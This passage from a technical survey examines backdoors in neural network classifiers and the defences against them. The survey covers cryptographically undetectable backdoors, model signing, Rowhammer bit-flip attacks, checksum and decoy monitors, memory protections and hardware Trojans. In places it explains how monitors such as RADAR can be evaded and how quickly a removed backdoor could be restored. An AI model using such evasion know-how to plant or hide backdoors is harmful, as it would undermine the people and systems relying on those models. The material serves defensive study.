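In their control experiment, a random key flipped 49% to 50% of answers, so this model is easy to fool without the backdoor. If each try were independent, someone who could query the model and test five random shifts would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one that flips a given answer. This fits a criticism in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) that people without the key can efficiently outperform the key holder in the CLWE construction, a theoretical version of the trigger-only problem.

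For deeper networks, Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor whose key gives a provable advantage. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The trainer hides a vector z such that x and x + z produce almost the same output. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one only slightly better than by guessing. This is a looser kind of backdoor, because the key holder makes two different inputs produce almost the same output rather than choosing a label.

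None of these results covers the pretrained models that most people download. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the original white-box proof applies to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Nobody can specify such a distribution for a pretrained model's weights, so there is no precise standard for what a clean pretrained model should look like.

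### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A victim who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making several copies of each input with random noise added and averaging the model's answers, so that a small trigger no longer matters. The victim has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger. The attacker can also make the model give wrong answers for a whole range of similar inputs, including every noisy copy.

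Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this by sending the model inputs that are far from the suspicious one. They illustrate the idea with a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and calculates:

(x + u) + (y − u)

With n = 100, x = 20, y = 30 and u = 57, the program computes 77, then 73, then 77 + 73 = 150, which is 50 modulo 100. All three calculations use numbers that look random, so an attacker who has corrupted the answer to 20 + 30 gains nothing. Each calculation is wrong at most 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

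Because this method needs only the model's answers, it would in principle work equally well against poisoned data, a flipped bit or a malicious chip, as long as the model is right on most ordinary inputs. But the user must know a relation between the right answers, such as (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove their results for tasks whose true labels are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain simple functions of yes-or-no inputs. Nobody knows a comparable rule for working out what a photograph shows from the correct labels of several unrelated photographs.

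## Checks on stored weights, running memory and chips

An owner who has a trusted copy of a model can find a backdoor by comparing that copy with the model in use. Any difference is suspicious, so the owner doesn't need to know what a backdoor looks like. Comparison works well for files and less well for memory. It is hardest for chips, because owners rarely have a trustworthy chip to compare with.

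### What a signature covers

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one bit of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. To sign a model, the publisher computes its hash and uses a private key to produce a signature from the hash, which anyone can check with the matching public key. If the file has changed since the publisher signed it, the check fails.

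If an attacker breaks into a download server and edits the weights of a signed image classifier, the file no longer matches its signature, and a user who checks the signature will reject the file. But if the publisher unknowingly trained the classifier on poisoned photographs, the backdoor was already in the weights when the publisher signed them, so the file passes the check. A backdoored model signed by a malicious supplier passes for the same reason.

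*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), says a valid signature guarantees only that nobody tampered with the model between signing and verification. It doesn't guarantee that the model is robust, because that depends on the training. The paper recommends signing as early as possible, since an insider could alter the model between the end of training and publication. It also recommends checking the signature just before loading the weights into memory, though this check can't detect a bit that flips after loading.

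CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model is true only if users also check whose signature it is. An attacker can sign a backdoored copy with their own key and upload it under a similar name.

### What publishers sign today

A model usually consists of several files. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe a format that lists the hash of every file and puts one signature on the whole list. The list can cover weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer. A user who checks all the files would notice a change to a signed configuration file even if the weights were intact.

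According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which published the format, also worked with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. A signature made at upload can't reveal tampering that happened earlier. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes another scheme, which takes a standard for detecting altered media files and adapts it to datasets, software and models.

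Besides signing the files, a publisher can sign a statement about how they made the model or how it scored on a test. If someone later finds poison in a dataset, signed statements about which dataset each model was trained on help owners identify the affected models, but they don't show that a dataset was clean. At the time of CoSAI's paper, the OMS software didn't yet support such statements.

Fine-tuning or quantising a model produces new files, which need a new signature. If a supplier has prepared the weights so that quantisation activates a backdoor, an honest user may verify the original, quantise it and sign the harmful result.

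### Do memory faults leave a trace?

Tol and colleagues write that the wrong answers are the only trace of their attack once the program leaves memory. Roy and colleagues note that the flipped bits are never written back to disk. An auditor who reloads the model from its file therefore inspects a clean copy, and the attacker must flip the bits again to restore the backdoor.

Restarting the program doesn't always remove the altered bits. Operating systems often keep recently read files in memory, and some programs use those cached pages directly. If the altered bits are on such a page, the restarted program may use them again. Hashing the file on the same machine might also read the altered page and expose the change.

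Investigators can avoid this uncertainty by copying the weights out of the running program before anyone restarts it. They can then apply the program's normal conversions, if any, to the signed file and compare the result with the copy to find exactly which bits changed. A single changed bit could be an ordinary memory error, so they would also have to test how it affects the model's answers.

Some evidence can outlast the altered weights if the owner collects it:

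- **Inputs and answers.** If a service stores both, its owner can run the old inputs through a clean copy of the model. A picture that now gets a different label may contain the trigger.
- **Memory errors.** Servers with error-correcting memory can log the errors they repair. An attacker who searches for weak cells may cause a burst of them, even before touching the model.
- **Memory activity.** Processors have counters for events such as memory accesses, and Rowhammer requires an unusual number of these. Somebody has to monitor or save the counts while the attack is happening.

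Neither paper tests whether such records would expose its attack. Tol and colleagues list monitoring with processor counters among the defences that can't fully prevent Rowhammer, but a record could still help investigators after an attack. So the claim that memory faults leave no trace is well supported for the model file, but not for the whole machine.

### How long each backdoor lasts

The table compares what happens to each kind of backdoor when the owner takes one of four ordinary steps.

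| Backdoor | Reload the saved model | Fine-tune it on clean data | Retrain from random weights on clean data | Move to a different machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | lasts | may weaken | ends | lasts |
| Weights edited by a supplier | lasts | lasts in some tests, ends in others | ends | lasts |
| Altered architecture | lasts | usually lasts | can last | lasts |
| Malicious compiler | lasts | returns at the next compilation | returns at the next compilation | lasts if the owner keeps the compiled program or compiler |
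| Bit flips in a running model | ends | ends if training starts from the saved file | ends | ends if the owner loads the saved file |
| Bit flips during fine-tuning | lasts | lasted in the two models tested | ends | lasts |
| Hardware Trojan that replaces weights | lasts | can last | probably ends until the attacker reprograms the chip | ends if the new chip is clean |

Reloading the model every hour would remove any backdoor in the running model's memory within an hour, but an attacker who is still on the machine may be able to restore it quickly. Tol and colleagues needed about 400 milliseconds of memory access per bit flip during the attack. At that rate, restoring their ten-flip backdoor would take about four seconds and the 1,475-flip one about ten minutes, not counting the time needed to put the weights back on the right memory pages.

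### Checking weights while the model runs

An owner can also hash the weights in memory at regular intervals, but an attack can succeed between checks. If the check runs every ten minutes, an attacker can flip a bit just after one check, submit a triggered picture a minute later, and get the wrong answer well before the next check. That may be enough to open a door, but not to keep a content filter disabled for a week. The attacker would also find it hard to undo the change before the next check, because a weak memory cell usually flips in only one direction.

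To close this gap, the computer has to check the weights every time it uses them. General-purpose hashes are slow for this, so Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, designed a two-bit checksum for models with 8-bit weights. The computer divides the weights into groups and calculates the sum M of each group:

first bit = ⌊M / 128⌋ mod 2

second bit = ⌊M / 256⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. The correct checksums are stored on the processor chip, where Rowhammer can't reach them.

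Suppose a group adds up to 60, which gives 0 for both bits. Flipping the top bit of one weight from 0 to 1 lowers the sum by 128, to −68. Dividing by 128 and rounding down gives −1, an odd number, so the first bit becomes 1 and the computer detects the change. Two such flips in one group lower the sum by 256, which leaves the first bit at 0 but changes the second. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out. To stop attackers from exploiting this, a secret key determines which weights are subtracted instead of added, and each group combines weights from distant parts of a layer.

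Jingtao Li and colleagues tested RADAR against attacks that ruin a model's accuracy with ten bit flips. On an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, it detected 9.6 of the ten on average. Setting every weight in the affected groups to zero then raised accuracy from 0.18% to between 60.69% and 66.33%, depending on group size, compared with 69.79% before the attack. The abstract's figure of "above 69%" doesn't match these results. The checksums took up 5.6 kilobytes and, in a simulation, added less than 1% to the running time.

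These detection rates don't apply to backdoors. Of the 1,000 sabotage flips the researchers analysed for ResNet-18, 913 hit the top bit, which RADAR is designed to protect. A flip that changes a weight by 64 alters the checksum only if it moves the sum past a multiple of 128, which happens about half the time. A change of 32 does so about a quarter of the time. Repeating the check doesn't help, because the sum stays the same. RADAR would therefore probably miss at least half of the one-bit backdoors made with SOLEFLIP, which raise a weight by at most 64.

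The attack by Roy and colleagues should be much easier to catch, because it flips at least 70 bits in an 8-bit ResNet-20. Even if those flips were spread evenly over all eight bit positions, RADAR would detect about a quarter of them, and a single detection raises an alarm. Roy and colleagues leave detection by live monitoring to future work.

### Decoys for the attacker

Another approach is to check only the weights that an attacker is most likely to choose. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroPots*, exploit the fact that many bit-flip attacks look for weights with large gradients. For a weight between neurons i and j, the gradient is:

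gradient = (output of neuron i) × (error signal at neuron j)

The defender chooses a few "honey neurons" and increases their output, which enlarges the gradients of the weights leading out of them. An attacker's search is then likely to select those weights. The defender protects them with checksums and uses a stored backup to restore any that change.

About 0.5% of the weights in ResNet-34 are decoys. Checking and repairing them adds 0.69 milliseconds, or about 5%, to a 14-millisecond prediction and takes 99 kilobytes for a 22-megabyte model. Qi Liu and colleagues report that the method misses almost no attacks, but acknowledge that an attacker who knows exactly where the decoys are can bypass it completely.

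This method was also designed mainly for attacks that reduce accuracy or make the model misclassify chosen inputs without a trigger. It might detect the backdoor by Tol and colleagues, who pick the weight with the largest gradient in each group, but it is less likely to detect OneFlip, whose attacker doesn't choose weights by gradient.

Checking the weights may not be enough to protect a model that has been compiled into a standalone program. *BitShield* reports that compiled models give attackers new targets, and that defences designed for models in ordinary machine-learning software fail to protect compiled ones. It proposes a defence for these programs.

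### Countermeasures against the ten-flip attack

Tol and colleagues examined seven countermeasures against their own attack.

| Countermeasure | How it works | What Tol and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Binarised network | reduces weights to two possible values, so the model fills fewer memory pages | ResNet-32 filled only 65 pages, and 65 flips were too few for a backdoor, but the network is less accurate |
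| Weight clustering | trains the weights to gather around two values | 112 flips gave 43.42% success at 89.66% clean accuracy, or 98.49% success at 9.9% |
| Weight reconstruction | spreads the effect of a changed weight over other weights | success fell from 91.46% to 32.89%, but an attacker who planned for the defence reached 94.04% |
| DeepDyve | a second model checks each answer, and the first repeats its calculation if they disagree | the repeat uses the same altered weights, so it gives the same wrong answer |
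| Weight encoding | computes extra codes that reveal changed weights | protecting all of ResNet-34 would take an estimated 834 extra seconds and add 446% to storage |
| RADAR | compares two-bit checksums | an attacker could avoid the top bits, and protecting every bit would add up to an estimated 40.11% to ResNet-20's running time |
| SentiNet | looks for a small area of the picture that determines the answer | the altered model focused on the trigger, but sometimes the clean model did too |

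They conclude that each defence fails, adds too much overhead or lowers accuracy. The evidence varies. They ran the attack against the first three, but only estimated the overhead of weight encoding and RADAR, and rejected DeepDyve by argument. For SentiNet, they looked at four pictures. They don't report how well their attack works when it avoids the top bits.

The binarised network's success depends on the attacker being limited to one bit flip per page. Roy and colleagues' attack flips several bits on the same page, so a smaller model might not stop it.

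### Error correction and extra refreshes

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each small block of data, typically eight for every 64 bits. The usual scheme corrects one wrong bit per block and detects two, but it can miss three or more.

Error correction makes a single-flip backdoor much harder to plant. Without it, an attacker searching 128 megabytes on the module with 34 weak cells per page could expect to find about 34 suitable pages. If the 64-bit block containing the target bit must also have at least two other weak cells, the chance of finding a suitable page falls to about 6%. On a module with about one weak cell per page, that chance is roughly two in a million.

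These estimates assume that weak cells are scattered at random, and they ignore the direction of the flips. A larger search would improve the attacker's chances. An attacker could expect to find about four suitable pages in 8 gigabytes of the more vulnerable memory. However, the additional flips also alter the model, and failed attempts may appear in the error log or crash the machine.

Refresh-based protection is meant to prevent bit flips. The memory chip detects rows that a program uses unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Researchers got past this in DDR4 memory by searching for irregular access patterns that the chip doesn't detect. Tol and colleagues cite one method that caused flips in 99.9% of rows on protected DDR4 chips, and an earlier attack that defeated error correction. Refreshing all memory more often also helps, but it takes time and energy and doesn't fully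 prevent the attack.

As The Hacker News reported, the error correction built into DDR5 chips doesn't stop Rowhammer. It is still unclear how well a backdoor attack would work on these chips, because all the researchers who planted backdoors by flipping bits in real main memory used DDR3 or DDR4.

*DNN-Defender* (2023) proposes protecting a quantised model's weights by moving data between rows inside the memory chip. The paper reports that targeted flips then do no more damage than random ones, and that the defence doesn't reduce accuracy. This would be a large improvement, since Jingtao Li and colleagues cite a test in which 100 random flips lowered a quantised model's accuracy by less than 1%. The defence requires a change to the memory hardware, so owners can't simply add it to the modules they already have.

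### Keeping weights off weak pages

Roy and colleagues suggest a defence that needs no new hardware. The defender maps the weak cells, as an attacker would, so that the operating system can avoid putting a model's weights on any page that contains one.

They tested the idea on module B with ResNet-20. Clean accuracy under attack rose to 91% for both versions, from 86% for the 8-bit one and 85% for the 32-bit one. The attack's success rate fell to 62% and 49% respectively, the rates with the trigger alone, so the defence removed the memory faults' entire contribution.

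Between 7.1% and 60.9% of the tested pages had weak cells, depending on the module. If the rest of an 8-gigabyte module were equally weak, about 0.6 to 4.9 gigabytes would be unavailable for weights. Other programs could still use those pages, so the restriction would hardly affect a small network like ResNet-20, but it would matter much more for a model that needs most of the memory.

Making the map could also take a long time, about 100 hours for 8 gigabytes at the speed at which Tol and colleagues profiled their memory.

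This protection depends on how completely the map records weak cells. Roy and colleagues mapped the modules with a fairly mild pattern of memory access and note that more intense patterns produce more flips. An attacker who uses a more intense pattern might find weak cells on pages that the defender considers safe.

To save memory, Roy and colleagues suggest excluding only the pages with the most weak cells, since their attack needs just 18 to 130 pages. They haven't tested this against an attacker who adapts to it. It could be a poor defence against OneFlip, which works best on a page with one weak cell in the right place and few others, because such pages would stay in use.

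### What an inspector can learn from a chip

The best way to find a hardware Trojan would be to compare the suspicious chip with a clean one, but Warnecke and colleagues point out that no clean version exists if the designer or one of its suppliers added the Trojan. A formal proof that the circuit behaves correctly doesn't help either, because the attacker would be the one producing it.

An inspector can instead remove the chip's layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and use software to reconstruct the circuit. This requires specialised equipment, rare skills and a lot of money. The inspector must then find a tiny malicious part in an unfamiliar design. Imaging is more useful when only the factory is suspected, because the inspector can compare the pictures with the original design. But removing the layers destroys the chip, so the result applies only to the sample,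 not to the chips customers are using.

Functional tests give the chip inputs and check its outputs. They can't find Warnecke and colleagues' Trojan before the attacker programs it, because until then the chip has no false weights to load and calculates everything correctly. Afterwards, a test that checks only the predicted labels is unlikely to reveal much unless one of the pictures contains the trigger.

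Warnecke and colleagues suggest running the same quantised model in ordinary software and comparing many of its outputs with the chip's. This can show that the chip gives wrong answers, but the inspector still doesn't know the trigger. Comparing the scores for every label might work better than comparing only the final answers, since replaced weights can shift the scores slightly even on clean pictures. This comparison wouldn't expose *HAMLOCK*'s circuit, which changes the scores only when the trigger is present.

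Comparing two chips of the same type will not reveal a Trojan that is active in both. A different manufacturer's chip is a better reference, but processors without Trojans can also disagree because of rounding, especially when the model has been altered as in Möller and colleagues' attack. A mismatch therefore does not show whether the cause is the chip, the model or harmless rounding.

The owner may be able to disable a Trojan without finding it. Warnecke and colleagues' Trojan circuit identifies its target by where the weights are stored, so they suggest changing the order in which the computer sends weights to the chip. The circuit remains in the chip but can no longer identify the weights it is meant to replace.
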